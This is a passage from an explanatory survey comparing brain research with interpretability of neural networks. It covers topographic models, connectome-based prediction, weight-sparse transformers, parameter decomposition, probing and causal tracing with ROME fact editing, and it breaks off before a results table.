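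Guest and Martin (2023) pointed out that if a network works like a brain, its activity should predict the brain's, but successful prediction does not prove that the network works like a brain. A low score on a fair test is therefore better evidence against a resemblance than a high score is for one. Positive evidence has to come from more specific predictions, especially about the effects of changing the network or its training.

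### One network for faces and objects

For example, the human visual system has areas that respond much more strongly to faces than to other objects. These areas might be innate, or they might develop because people see so many faces.

In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) first trained some networks to recognise objects and others to recognise faces. Each kind of network was poor at the other's task, so features learned for one task do not automatically serve the other. They then trained a single network on both tasks, without assigning any units to faces in its design. According to The Transmitter, this network had more than 100 million weights and learned 450 kinds of object and the names of 1,700 celebrities.

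The researchers then lesioned the network. Disabling some units impaired face recognition but not object recognition, and disabling others did the reverse, which is a double dissociation. Damage to an early layer harmed both tasks equally. The network therefore used a shared first stage for both tasks and separated them later. MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition* notes that face recognition in the brain also begins with general visual processing and ends in parts devoted to faces.

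The network became specialised without an innate face system, so specialisation does not require one. The experiment cannot settle whether infants have one anyway. In training, the network had to distinguish 1,700 individuals whose faces all have the same basic shape, which requires much more detail than telling a chair from a dog. The demands of the task could therefore have caused the separation, which is how Dobs and colleagues interpret it.

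Dobs and colleagues knew of no food area in the brain and expected a network trained on food and objects not to separate the two tasks, but it partly did. Other teams have since found areas in the human visual system that respond selectively to food. According to an abstract for a talk on the work, listed by World Wide, networks trained on food or cars together with objects separated the tasks less than networks trained on faces and objects. Specialisation in these networks varies in degree, as it does in language models.

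### Adding a spatial loss

In the brain, neurons that respond to faces lie close together, as do V1 neurons that respond most strongly to similar angles. Units in a fully connected layer have no spatial positions, so the ten groups in the robot study were arbitrary.

Topographic models give each unit a fixed position on a flat sheet and add a second goal to training. The usual justification is wiring. Long nerve fibres take up space and energy, and neurons with similar responses probably need to exchange signals, so a brain saves fibre by keeping them close. The models do not normally count the wiring itself. They use a substitute, the spatial loss, which is low when nearby units respond alike:

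total loss = task loss + α × spatial loss

spatial loss = 1 − corr(r, D)

Here r lists how strongly the responses of each pair of units correlate across many images, and D lists how close each pair is, calculated as 1/(distance + 1). The number α sets how much the layout matters compared with the task.

If units A, B and C sit in a row at positions 0, 1 and 4, the closeness values for the pairs AB, AC and BC are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.25. If the responses of these pairs correlate at 0.8, 0.1 and 0.2, the correlations track the closeness values almost perfectly and the spatial loss is about 0. If A instead responds like the distant C, with correlations of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2, the loss is 1.73. The positions are fixed, so training can reduce the loss only by adjusting the weights until A responds more like B.

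### Maps in models of vision

Margalit and colleagues used ImageNet photographs without labels to train such a network to produce similar outputs for two altered versions of the same photograph and different outputs for different photographs. They compared an early layer with macaque V1, where the preferred angle changes gradually across the surface and rotates around points called pinwheels.

| Measure | Macaque V1 | With spatial loss | Without spatial loss | Untrained |
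|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness of the map of preferred angles | 0.68 | 0.64–0.83 | 0.28–0.39 | 0.03–0.04 |
| Smoothness of the map of preferred stripe width | 0.53 | 0.38–0.54 | 0.23–0.36 | 0.02–0.03 |
| Pinwheel density | About 3.1 | 2.0–2.3 | 0.2–0.8 | 0 |
| Units tuned to one angle | 45% | 20–31% | 35–50% | 1–3% |

The spatial loss made the maps much more like the monkey's, but it also reduced the share of sharply tuned units, which was close to the monkey's without the spatial loss. Accuracy at naming objects fell from 48.5% to 43.9%.

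A later layer developed patches that preferred faces, bodies, places or written characters. The number and size of the patches did not differ significantly from those in the human brain. Units that preferred faces overlapped with those that preferred bodies about as much as in people. Unlike the human brain, the network also had patches for objects in general and a large place-selective patch between face patches.

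Later models extended the method to other parts of vision. *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* (2023) dropped convolutional networks' reuse of the same weights across the image, a feature with no equivalent in the brain. It still obtained maps of edges and categories, and found that the layout helped reproduce aspects of human visual behaviour. *Self-organized MT Direction Maps Emerge from Spatiotemporal Contrastive Optimization* (2026) moved from still images to motion and obtained maps of direction like those in MT, a brain area that responds to motion.

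### Built-in and emergent features of the maps

These maps are expected to be smooth, because the spatial loss rewards smoothness. *Topographic Deep Artificial Neural Networks (TDANNs) predict face selectivity topography* (2019), which introduced the first such model, derived its spatial loss from recordings of the monkey cortex that the model was meant to explain. Margalit and colleagues set the size of each sheet from measurements of the human brain and gave the units starting positions that follow the layout of the image. They chose α = 0.25 because it best reproduced the brain's maps. Some of the agreement on the number and size of patches therefore comes from fitting the models to brain data.

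Other properties were not built in, since the loss has no term for faces, pinwheels or the closeness of face and body patches. When the researchers kept the same spatial loss but trained the network to name objects from labels, the face patches disappeared, so smoothness alone cannot produce them. The value of 0.25 also gave the best result in the one-to-one comparison with human voxels, which does not use positions. The spatial loss makes units respond more alike, so their activity varies in fewer independent ways. By one measure, the number of independent ways was about 17 in the human visual area, 28 in the network without the spatial loss and 13 with it. The spatial loss thus made the responses themselves somewhat more brain-like. It also shortened the simulated fibres needed to connect one layer to the next, although the network was not directly trained to shorten them.

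Doshi and Konkle (2023), in *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, arranged the features of an already trained network on a smooth map. Regions for faces and scenes appeared, along with larger divisions between living and non-living things and between big and small objects. The trained features already contained these distinctions, and the map only laid them out in space. On this view, a face area could be the part of a continuous map where face-like features fall, rather than a separately designed module.

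### Maps of language

Rathi and colleagues applied the spatial loss to a language model, TopoLM. It has 12 blocks and places the 784 outputs of each attention and feed-forward part on a 28 by 28 grid. They shuffled the positions separately for each layer. Without this step, the model lowered the spatial loss by copying one pattern from layer to layer.

In the human brain, nouns and verbs activate different clusters of tissue. Rathi and colleagues measured this clustering with Moran's I, which is near 0 when neighbouring positions are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. The brain scored 0.96. TopoLM, a language model trained with a spatial loss, scored 0.48, and the same model without that loss scored 0.11. But each fMRI voxel averages over many neurons, which smooths any map. When the researchers blurred the models' activations in the same way, TopoLM rose to 0.81 and the ordinary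 model to 0.60. Measurement blur alone could therefore produce more than half of the brain's apparent clustering in a network with no meaningful layout. The useful comparison is between the two models after blurring, where the difference is 0.21, down from 0.37 in the raw scores.

TopoLM also matched a finer finding from an earlier brain study, which had found separate responses to nouns and verbs for concrete words but not for abstract ones. TopoLM's clustering was 0.80 for concrete words and 0.23 for abstract ones, while the ordinary model showed no such difference. TopoLM also formed clusters that responded more strongly to sentences than to strings of non-words. But unlike the human language network, neither TopoLM nor the ordinary model responded more strongly to sentences than to unconnected real words.

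*Topoformer* (2025) obtained a spatial layout by restricting which units connect to one another, without adding a loss term. When Rathi and colleagues tested this model, neighbouring units behaved similarly, but few of them distinguished nouns from verbs. The comparison is not controlled, because Topoformer was trained on far less text and has only one attention head per layer, but it shows that a smooth map can be organised around different distinctions from those in the brain.

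The spatial layout did little harm to TopoLM's performance. Its accuracy on a grammar test fell from 76% to 71%, its score on a set of other language tasks rose from 0.65 to 0.68, and its correlation with brain recordings fell from 0.80 to 0.78. Regression scores therefore barely reflect this layout, the one property that TopoLM was built to share with the brain.

### One sheet for sight, sound and language

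Earlier topographic models gave each layer its own sheet, whereas the cortex is continuous. To build Topo-Omni, AlKhamissi and colleagues joined all the layers of Qwen2.5-Omni into a single sheet, with vision and hearing side by side and language above them. They added the spatial loss and continued training on 4,364 videos. To preserve the model's abilities, they trained it to reproduce captions from the original version.

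Clusters for faces, places, bodies, objects and words formed in the visual part, and clusters for speech and voices formed in the auditory part. Across ten kinds of stimulus, the face cluster's responses correlated at 0.88 with those of the human face area, and the object cluster's at 0.89 with those of its counterpart. The correlations for places (0.63) and words (0.61) were not statistically significant. In the language part, the contrast between sentences and non-words produced a strong cluster, arithmetic a weaker one, and stories about false beliefs the weakest.

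The researchers placed the model's parts for sight, sound and language next to one another, so the broad division between them comes from the design. Only the clusters within each part emerged from training. A version trained without the spatial loss matched the human response profiles about as well. The spatial loss gathers selective units together but does not create their selectivity. The model had smooth maps of the visual field, but it lacked some familiar features of the brain, such as clear pinwheels.

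AlKhamissi and colleagues then tested whether the model uses its face cluster. They calculated the average difference between the cluster's activations on faces and on everything else, and subtracted it from the 10% of units most selective for faces. The model almost entirely stopped identifying faces, while its recognition of bodies, scenes and objects largely survived. Suppressing the clusters for those categories left face recognition almost intact. Adding the difference instead made the model detect faces in nearly all images. This is good evidence that its answers depend on the cluster. However, the intervention is more targeted than a lesion, which would only remove information. Subtracting the difference gives the rest of the model activations for a face that resemble those for an average non-face.

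### Predictions about real brains

AlKhamissi and colleagues tested whether a topographic model, Topo-Omni, could predict something nobody had yet observed in the brain. They sorted short film clips into groups by meaning and used the model's activity to decide which groups to keep. They then examined fMRI recordings of 83 people who had watched the same films. The group of faces activated areas close to the known face areas, which confirmed that the procedure could work. Two other groups, animals and natural landscapes, activated parts of the right prefrontal cortex that researchers had not previously linked to them.

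These may be new functional areas, but the evidence is preliminary. It comes from one set of films, and clips of animals differ from other clips in movement, sound and emotional effect, any of which could activate the prefrontal cortex. The spatial layout may not have been necessary, since AlKhamissi and colleagues say a version of the model without it could serve the same purpose. Repeating the test with new films and new viewers would show whether the areas respond to animals and landscapes themselves.

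Electrical stimulation depends much more directly on the layout, because current spreads to neighbouring neurons. Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, used topographic networks to plan stimulation experiments in two macaques. The monkeys had electrodes in their inferior temporal cortex and had to choose which of two pictures matched a sample. The researchers recorded responses to 4,000 images and found the position on the model's sheet where a simulated grid of electrodes responded most like the real one. They then simulated the current, which weakened with distance, and selected the electrodes and pictures that should shift the monkeys' choices most.

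In the first experiment, the predicted shifts correlated with the actual ones at 0.58 in one monkey and 0.53 in the other, but stimulation did not reliably push their choices in the intended direction. Only one monkey could complete the second experiment because the other's electrodes had deteriorated. Stimulation pushed the remaining monkey's choices in the intended direction, but the model no longer predicted which sites would have larger effects (a correlation of 0.09). Neither experiment included randomly chosen sites and pictures for comparison, so the shift in the second might have occurred without the model's guidance.

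## Reading knowledge from connections in brains and from weights in networks

Comparisons of activity show how networks and brains respond to an input. Both store what they have learned in their connections, so the most direct way to recover it would be to read those connections.

### What a connectome contains

To map a connectome, researchers cut brain tissue into very thin slices, photograph the slices with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from one slice to the next. The map shows which neurons connect and through how many synapses. It gives only a rough idea of how strongly each synapse acts, and it doesn't show how much input a neuron needs before it fires. It also leaves out neuromodulators, chemicals that can spread through the tissue and change the behaviour of many neurons at once.

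The weights of an artificial network are a much fuller record than a connectome. Every connection has an exact strength, positive or negative, every unit applies a known function, and no signal travels outside the connections. Anyone who has the weights and the network's design can calculate the activation of every unit for any input, which is not possible with a connectome alone.

Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* describes another advantage, feature visualisation. To find out what a unit detects, a researcher starts with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusts it to increase the unit's activation. If a whole dog's head appears, the unit probably detects heads, and if only an eye appears, it probably detects eyes. These are hard to tell apart using ordinary photographs, because a photograph of a dog's head usually shows its eyes too. Neuroscientists also design images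 for real neurons, but the results are less conclusive because they have to use an artificial network as a model of the neuron, and some of what appears may activate only the model.

According to *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), an attendee's account of the 2026 Cosyne conference on computational neuroscience, Olah argued there that language models are easier to study than brains, so researchers who cannot understand the models probably cannot understand brains either. Success with models, however, would not guarantee success with brains. Brains do have an advantage, because many neurons belong to recognisable types that recur from animal to animal with similar connections, while the units in a layer of an artificial network usually have no such types.

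### Predicting activity from the wiring of a fly

The best-known prediction from a connectome depends on these cell types. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled the part of the fruit fly's brain that detects visual motion. They took the connections among 64 types of neuron from the connectome. The properties of the neurons and the strengths of the synapses were unknown, so they treated these as free parameters and gave all neurons of the same type the same values. They used backpropagation to adjust the parameters until the model could detect motion in videos.

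The researchers did not fit the model to recordings from flies, yet its activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. This is strong evidence that wiring constrains activity. But the researchers also had to know what task the circuit performs, because they trained the model to do it.

A simple example shows why the wiring may not be enough. Suppose two identical neurons excite each other with strength w, and each also receives an outside input of 1. If a neuron multiplies its total input by a gain g, the steady activity a of each neuron satisfies

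a = g(1 + wa), so a = g/(1 − gw).

With w = 0.5, the activity is 2 if g is 1, and 6 if g is 1.5. The wiring is the same in both cases, and a connectome does not contain g. Recording one of the neurons would reveal g, which would make it possible to predict the activity of the other.

Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied this problem in larger networks with feedback loops. In their theory, as summarised in *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*, one wiring diagram can allow many patterns of activity, but recordings from a small subset of the neurons can determine which one occurs. Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017) had likewise noted in *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome* that realistic models of spiking neurons remain underconstrained even with the best available data on connections.

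Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, used the connections of six cell types in the fly's visual system to work out which parts of the visual field influence each cell. If those parts form a line, the cell should respond most to a line at the same angle. He predicted that the six types belong to a circuit for seeing shapes, which experiments would need to test.

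Such tests are necessary because the same wiring can support different conclusions. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* describes earlier analyses that found short paths between almost any two neurons in the fly's brain, which could mean that signals spread easily across it. The study modelled how activity would flow along the connections and found small groups of neurons that barely affect the rest. Both findings can be correct, because a path between two neurons may carry very little signal. Researchers would have to stimulate neurons in living flies to find out how far signals spread.

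### Wiring and activity in one mouse

*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* describes a data set, released in 2025, that combines recordings of neurons with a map of their wiring. Researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons in an awake mouse as it watched videos, then mapped the same tissue, which contained more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. So far they have corrected the tracing of only some of the neurons.

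The main result, reported in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, is that neurons with similar responses are more likely to be connected, both within and between visual areas. To compare the neurons' responses more fully than the recordings allowed, the researchers trained an artificial network to predict how each neuron would respond to any video. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* works in the opposite direction from Seung, predicting features of the neurons' anatomy from models of their activity.

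These studies link wiring to function but do not recover what an individual animal has learned. Every healthy fly can detect motion, so the circuit for it is much the same in each one. A memory is harder to read because it distinguishes one animal from others with a very similar wiring plan. Much of the difference probably lies in synapse strengths, which a connectome shows only roughly. A convincing test would be to predict from the connectome alone which of two smells a particular animal had learned to avoid.

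### Finding important units by how much their weights changed

With an artificial network, researchers can compare the exact weights before and after training. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* used this comparison to look for important units in the small digit network without removing them. For each unit in the first hidden layer, Meyes and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney U test to compare its 784 incoming weights, one per pixel, after training with the random starting weights. The test takes every pair of one trained weight and one starting weight, and counts how often the trained weight is larger. If training has not changed the distribution, the trained weight should be larger in about half of the pairs. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from half if the two distributions were the same.

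Removing units with lower p-values tended to do more harm. Four of the 20 units had weights whose distribution had not changed significantly, and removing any of these four did little harm. Meyes and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 400 first-layer units of 20 more networks. All but two of the networks' correlation coefficients fit the trend.

The p-value is a poor measure of how much the weights have changed, however. Let A be the share of pairs in which the trained weight is larger. With 784 weights in each set, the approximate p-values are:

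| A | p-value |
|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 0.53 | 0.04 |
| 0.56 | 0.00004 |
| 0.60 | Less than 0.00000000001 |

Raising A from 0.51 to 0.53 lowers the p-value by 0.45, while the larger increase from 0.56 to 0.60 barely changes it. The p-value also depends on the number of weights. If each unit had only 100 weights, an A of 0.56 would give a p-value of 0.14, although the change would be just as large.

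Using A itself would solve these problems but not two others. If training raises half of the weights and lowers the other half by the same amount, A can stay at 0.5 although every weight has changed. The test also ignores which pixel each weight belongs to, so shuffling a unit's trained weights would leave the p-value the same and probably make the unit useless. A better measure would compare each weight with its own starting value, for example

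change = √Σ(w_after − w_before)².

Part of the correlation may also be a trivial effect of inactive units. If a unit outputs zero for every image, backpropagation doesn't change its incoming weights, and removing the unit has no effect. A few such units alone would produce a correlation between weight change and importance. Removing unit 6 slightly lowered accuracy, so it is not completely inactive, but the analysis should still exclude any units that are.

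### Reading a curve detector

The amount of change shows at most which units have learned something. To find out what they have learned, researchers must interpret the pattern of the weights. In the classic example, from 2020 and 2021, Nick Cammarata, Olah and colleagues analysed a group of units in the image network InceptionV1 that respond to curves. Each unit responds most strongly to arcs that face a particular way.

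In a convolutional network, the connection from one kind of unit to another is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. For a unit that detects an arch, the weights from detectors of horizontal lines are positive at the top of the grid, where an arch is flat. The weights from detectors of lines that slope up to the right are positive on the left side, and those from detectors of lines that slope down to the right are positive on the right side. Weights from detectors of lines that would cut across the arch are negative. The positive weights trace the shape of the arch. Detectors for arches facing other directions have roughly the same pattern, rotated.

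According to *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, Cammarata and colleagues then tested their explanation of the circuit by rewriting a large part of the network from scratch and inserting it into the model. This is a more demanding test than ablation. Removing the curve detectors could show that the network needs them, but building working replacements requires an explanation detailed enough to specify the weights.

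Curves are an unusually easy case, because the detectors' inputs had already been identified as lines and the weights form a recognisable picture. Most weights in a language model have neither advantage. Several other obstacles apply to almost any network:

- **Interchangeable units.** As in the robot's network, the numbering of the units within a layer is arbitrary, so comparing the weights of two networks position by position is meaningless.
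- **Arbitrary scale.** If a unit uses the common function that turns negative sums into zero, doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones has no effect on the output. The size of a single weight therefore means little by itself.
- **Overlapping features.** If two units each represent several features, the weight between them may serve one pair of features and merely interfere with the others.
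- **Dependence on the input.** A weight has no effect when the unit that feeds it is inactive, so it may matter only for rare inputs.

Since 2025, researchers have tried to overcome these obstacles either by training networks whose weights are easier to read or by splitting the weights of existing networks into more meaningful parts.

### Training with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models at OpenAI in which most weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept, to about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. With so few connections, a model cannot easily spread one concept across many units.

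The models learned to continue Python code. Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to end text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it when the rest of the model was fixed at its mean activations. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely harmed performance on its task.

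The circuit for quotation marks has just nine connections. An early layer produces two signals. The first is positive for any opening quotation mark, and the second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text. The sign of the copied value determines which mark the model writes.

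Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a bracket signal over all the preceding text instead of counting the open brackets. Suppose the model writes two closing brackets if the average is above 0.15. Two open brackets among ten words and symbols give 0.2, so the answer is correct. Two among 20 give only 0.1, the same as one among ten, so the model should wrongly write only one closing bracket in a long list. Gao and colleagues found that the full model did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. They could also cause errors in the sparse model by placing an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list. Because nobody had observed these errors before, predicting them is better evidence that the circuit was understood than reproducing the model's correct answers would be.

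Even these circuits are not fully separate from the rest of the network. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the network, and parts that the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they studied by hand because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work.

The biggest disadvantage is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so the team does not expect to train a leading model this way. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) reports that keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still difficult.

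Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges", small functions that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect. The results show that the two models represent some of the same information, but not that they process it in the same way.

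Sparse connections may also make it easier to predict a brain's activity from its wiring. Lappalainen and colleagues found that their method for doing this was more likely to work when each neuron had few connections, as neurons in real brains do.

### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit explains what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore tested, in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, whether a short description could identify all the places where a weight matters.

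They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model examined those passages and wrote up to 100 candidate rules, such as "the previous word is a speech verb". The researchers then tested each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied:

recovery = 1 − (error with the weight restored where the rule applies − normal error) / (error with the weight removed − normal error)

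They also calculated the inverse, which is the same quantity with the weight restored only where the rule did not apply. Suppose the normal error is 2.000 and removing the weight raises it to 2.010. If restoring the weight only where the rule applies lowers the error to 2.001, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else leaves the error at 2.009, the inverse is 0.1. A good rule has a high recovery and a low inverse. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim required a recovery of at least 0.75 and an inverse of at most 0.25, and rejected rules that applied to more than half of the text.

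The table shows the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that passed. The last column counts only weights whose rules worked reliably across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Reliable on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

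The two story models are the fairest comparison because they share a design and training data. Sparse training raised the share of weights with a reliable description from 1.5% to 9.6%. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with large effects had one. Dense models have hardly any weights with effects that large, which makes their weights harder to test as well as harder to explain. But the sparse models did better even among weights with effects of similar size, so the difficulty of testing doesn't explain the whole gap.

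The rules also describe only when a weight matters. A weight that matters after speech verbs might help the model predict a name, a comma or a change of speaker, and the test does not show which.

### Splitting weights into components

The dense models' low scores suggest that individual weights are the wrong parts to study in an ordinary network. Parameter decomposition is an attempt to find better parts by writing the network's weights as a sum of components, each spread over many weights.

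The difficulty is that the same weights can be split in endless ways. For example,

[2 0; 0 2] = [2 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 2] = [1 1; 1 1] + [1 −1; −1 1],

where a semicolon separates the rows. Suppose the network only ever receives the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1). In the first split, both components contribute to every output. In the second, the first component turns (1, 1) into (2, 2) and (1, −1) into zero, while the other component does the reverse. Each input then needs only one component, which makes the second split a better description of how this network uses its weights.

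*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, January 2025) introduced the method and tested it on toy models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (June 2025) made it more practical by removing components at random to find which ones are needed for a given input. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) extended it to a small transformer and to GPT-2 small. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied the newest version of the method to nearly all the weight matrices in a language model with 67 million weights.

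Each of their components reads one pattern of activations and writes another. If v is the pattern it reads and u the pattern it writes, the component is the matrix uvᵀ, and the components together should add up to the original weights. A second network estimates how necessary each component c is for the current input, as a number g between 0 and 1. The researchers then multiply each component by a number m between g and 1:

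W′ = Σ m_c u_c v_cᵀ

A component with g = 1 has to stay at full strength, while one with g = 0 can be weakened by any amount or removed. Training keeps the values of g as low as possible while requiring the altered network to give almost the same output as the original. It also penalises components that are needed for many inputs, which favours splitting a component that does several jobs.

The network has to keep working for any permitted combination of m, not only when all the unnecessary components are removed. Suppose one component adds 2 to a word's score and another subtracts 2. Removing both has no effect, so a test that only removes them together would wrongly classify both as unnecessary. Removing just one changes the score by 2, which shows that the network uses them. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore try random combinations and also search for the combination that does the most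 damage.

They found about 10,000 active components, of which the model needed 205 on average for each word or piece of a word. Allowing the method up to eight times as many components barely changed the number it used. This suggests that the components reflect something in the network, since the number of learned features usually grows when researchers allow more of them. Many components also had recognisable roles. Two of them together direct attention to recent words across several attention heads, which would be hard to discover by removing one head at a time.

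The components still do not fully account for the model. When the researchers scaled each component by its estimated importance, the model predicted text only as well as the original had after about 9% of its training. The search for damaging combinations also succeeded if it ran long enough. The altered model's predictions differed moderately from the original's after 20 steps and completely after 320. Some supposedly unnecessary components must therefore matter in certain combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a decomposition need not survive every attack, because an attacker can add up tiny, meaningless effects, but they do not know how much robustness is enough.

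### When a small circuit is misleading

The search for damaging combinations also exposed a problem with circuits. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the components that help the model continue "The princess lost" with "her". The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586, and six components were enough to raise this to 0.895. They formed two simple paths, one carrying the information that a princess is female and the other signalling that a pronoun might follow "lost".

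But when the researchers searched for the most damaging way to restore some of the other components, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six components could produce the answer alone but could not counteract other parts of the model that make different words more likely. A circuit chosen to withstand such searches had 150 components, and the probability still fell to 0.443.

A circuit that performs better than the full model is therefore a warning sign, because it may leave out processes that compete with the right answer. Bushnaq and colleagues think this problem affects a large share of published work on circuits. It could affect the circuits of Gao and colleagues, who set everything outside a circuit to its mean at the same time. They acknowledge that this test is imperfect, but their correct prediction about long lists shows that the bracket circuit captures something the full model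 does.

### Changing a network through its components

If researchers understand what a component does, they should be able to change it and predict the result. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a component active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in a smiley. They left the pattern it reads unchanged and replaced the pattern it writes with one that favours the letter "o". The model then completed emoticons as surprised faces, while its predictions after colons in other contexts were largely unchanged.

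The researchers compared editing by hand with ordinary training of a small set of additional weights. Training on 947 examples produced the same change with fewer side effects than editing. Training on ten examples had fewer side effects near the emoticons but more in the rest of the text, so editing by hand may be most useful when examples are scarce. The researchers admit that they picked an easy case, because the model has several components that deal almost exclusively with emoticons.

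In a 2026 announcement carried by LessWrong (Curated & Popular), the team describes parameter decomposition as more or less ready for models that people care about. The team has not yet shown that the components remain as few and as readable in models in everyday use, which are far larger than the one with 67 million weights.

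## Facts and concepts recovered from trained networks

Researchers can recover particular facts and concepts from a network without explaining all of its weights, but "recover" has several meanings. Suppose a language model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". Researchers can locate this knowledge by finding the parts of the model that the answer depends on, decode it by predicting "Seattle" from the model's activations, or change it so that the model answers "Paris". They can also state it in words or examples that would help someone who didn't already know it.

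Success at decoding information from a network, editing it or stating it in words does not guarantee success at the others. A model may never use the information that an experimenter decodes from it, and editing one part may change an answer that normally comes from other parts. Stating what a network has learned is trivial when the experimenter already knows it, as with the Space Needle's location, but hard when people have no word for it. Budding notes that an observer's ability to describe a structure inside a network depends partly on the concepts they have.

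### What a decoder can add

A decoder, also called a probe, is a small model that an experimenter trains to predict some property from a network's activations. For example, a simple decoder might classify a word as a noun if a weighted sum of the activations is positive and as a verb if it is negative. The experimenter fits the weights using words with known labels. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) includes decoding among the methods from brain research that can be used to study AI.

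The risk is that a decoder learns a concept from the labels instead of finding it in the network. As with the regressions on brain recordings, a weighted sum of many units can fit almost any labelling of a smaller number of examples, including a random one. A decoder with hidden layers of its own can also compute things that the network does not. If a network merely passed on the pixels of a photograph, such a decoder could learn to recognise cats from the network's activations, even though the network had done nothing to distinguish cats from other objects.

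In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to check whether a decoder is reading information from the network or just memorising labels. The experimenter gives every word a random label, keeps that label fixed wherever the word occurs, and trains the same kind of decoder on these labels, which it can learn only by memorising. If one decoder scores 97% on real labels and 92% on random ones, while a simpler decoder scores 95% and 60%, the simpler one gives better evidence about the network despite its slightly lower accuracy on real labels. An untrained network of the same design provides another useful baseline. Neither control shows that the network uses the information; testing that requires intervening on the network.

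### Tracing a fact

The best-known attempt to locate facts is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced. It compares three runs of the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the experimenter records all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", so the model can no longer tell what the sentence is about.
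3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the experimenter resets the activations at one word and one layer to their clean values.

The effect of that position is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. If the probability is 0.92 in the clean run, close to 0 in the corrupted run and 0.37 in the restored run, restoring that position recovers about 40% of the lost probability. Causal tracing differs from ablation in that it restores one part of a corrupted run rather than removing one part of a working model.

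Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's name lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the original residual stream at the end of the name, in layer 15, regained 8.7 points. At that position, restoring feed-forward outputs regained up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues therefore proposed that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about a subject once the model has processed the subject's full name, and that attention later carries those facts to the end of the prompt, where the model answers.

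Causal tracing works on activations, not weights. Its mathematics comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for measuring how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Causal tracing did not come directly from neuroscience, although neuroscientists also manipulate parts of the brain to find causes.

### Rewriting a fact in the weights

Meng and colleagues then changed the weights using ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). They treated the last weight matrix of a feed-forward layer, W, as a memory that links keys to values. The key k is the pattern of activations that represents the subject, and the value Wk is what the layer adds to the residual stream. The idea of treating a matrix as a memory goes back to mathematical models published in 1972.

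To move the Space Needle to Paris, the experimenter first averages the key over 50 short random openings, so that it does not depend on one context. The next step is to search for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris" but changes little about how it continues "The Space Needle is a". The new matrix is

W′ = W + (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk),

where C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text and helps to protect the values linked to them.

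In a small example that leaves out C, k = (1, 0), Wk = (2, 0) and v* = (0, 2). After the edit, the layer outputs (0, 2) for the Space Needle. A subject with the key (0, 1) keeps its old value. A subject with the more similar key (0.6, 0.8) has its value shifted by 0.6 × (−2, 2) = (−1.2, 1.2), so an edit can also change the values of subjects that the model represents similarly.

The table shows results for 7,500 false facts in GPT-2 XL. The first two columns give the percentage of cases in which the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The last column gives the percentage in which it still gave the correct answer the higher probability for a similar subject.

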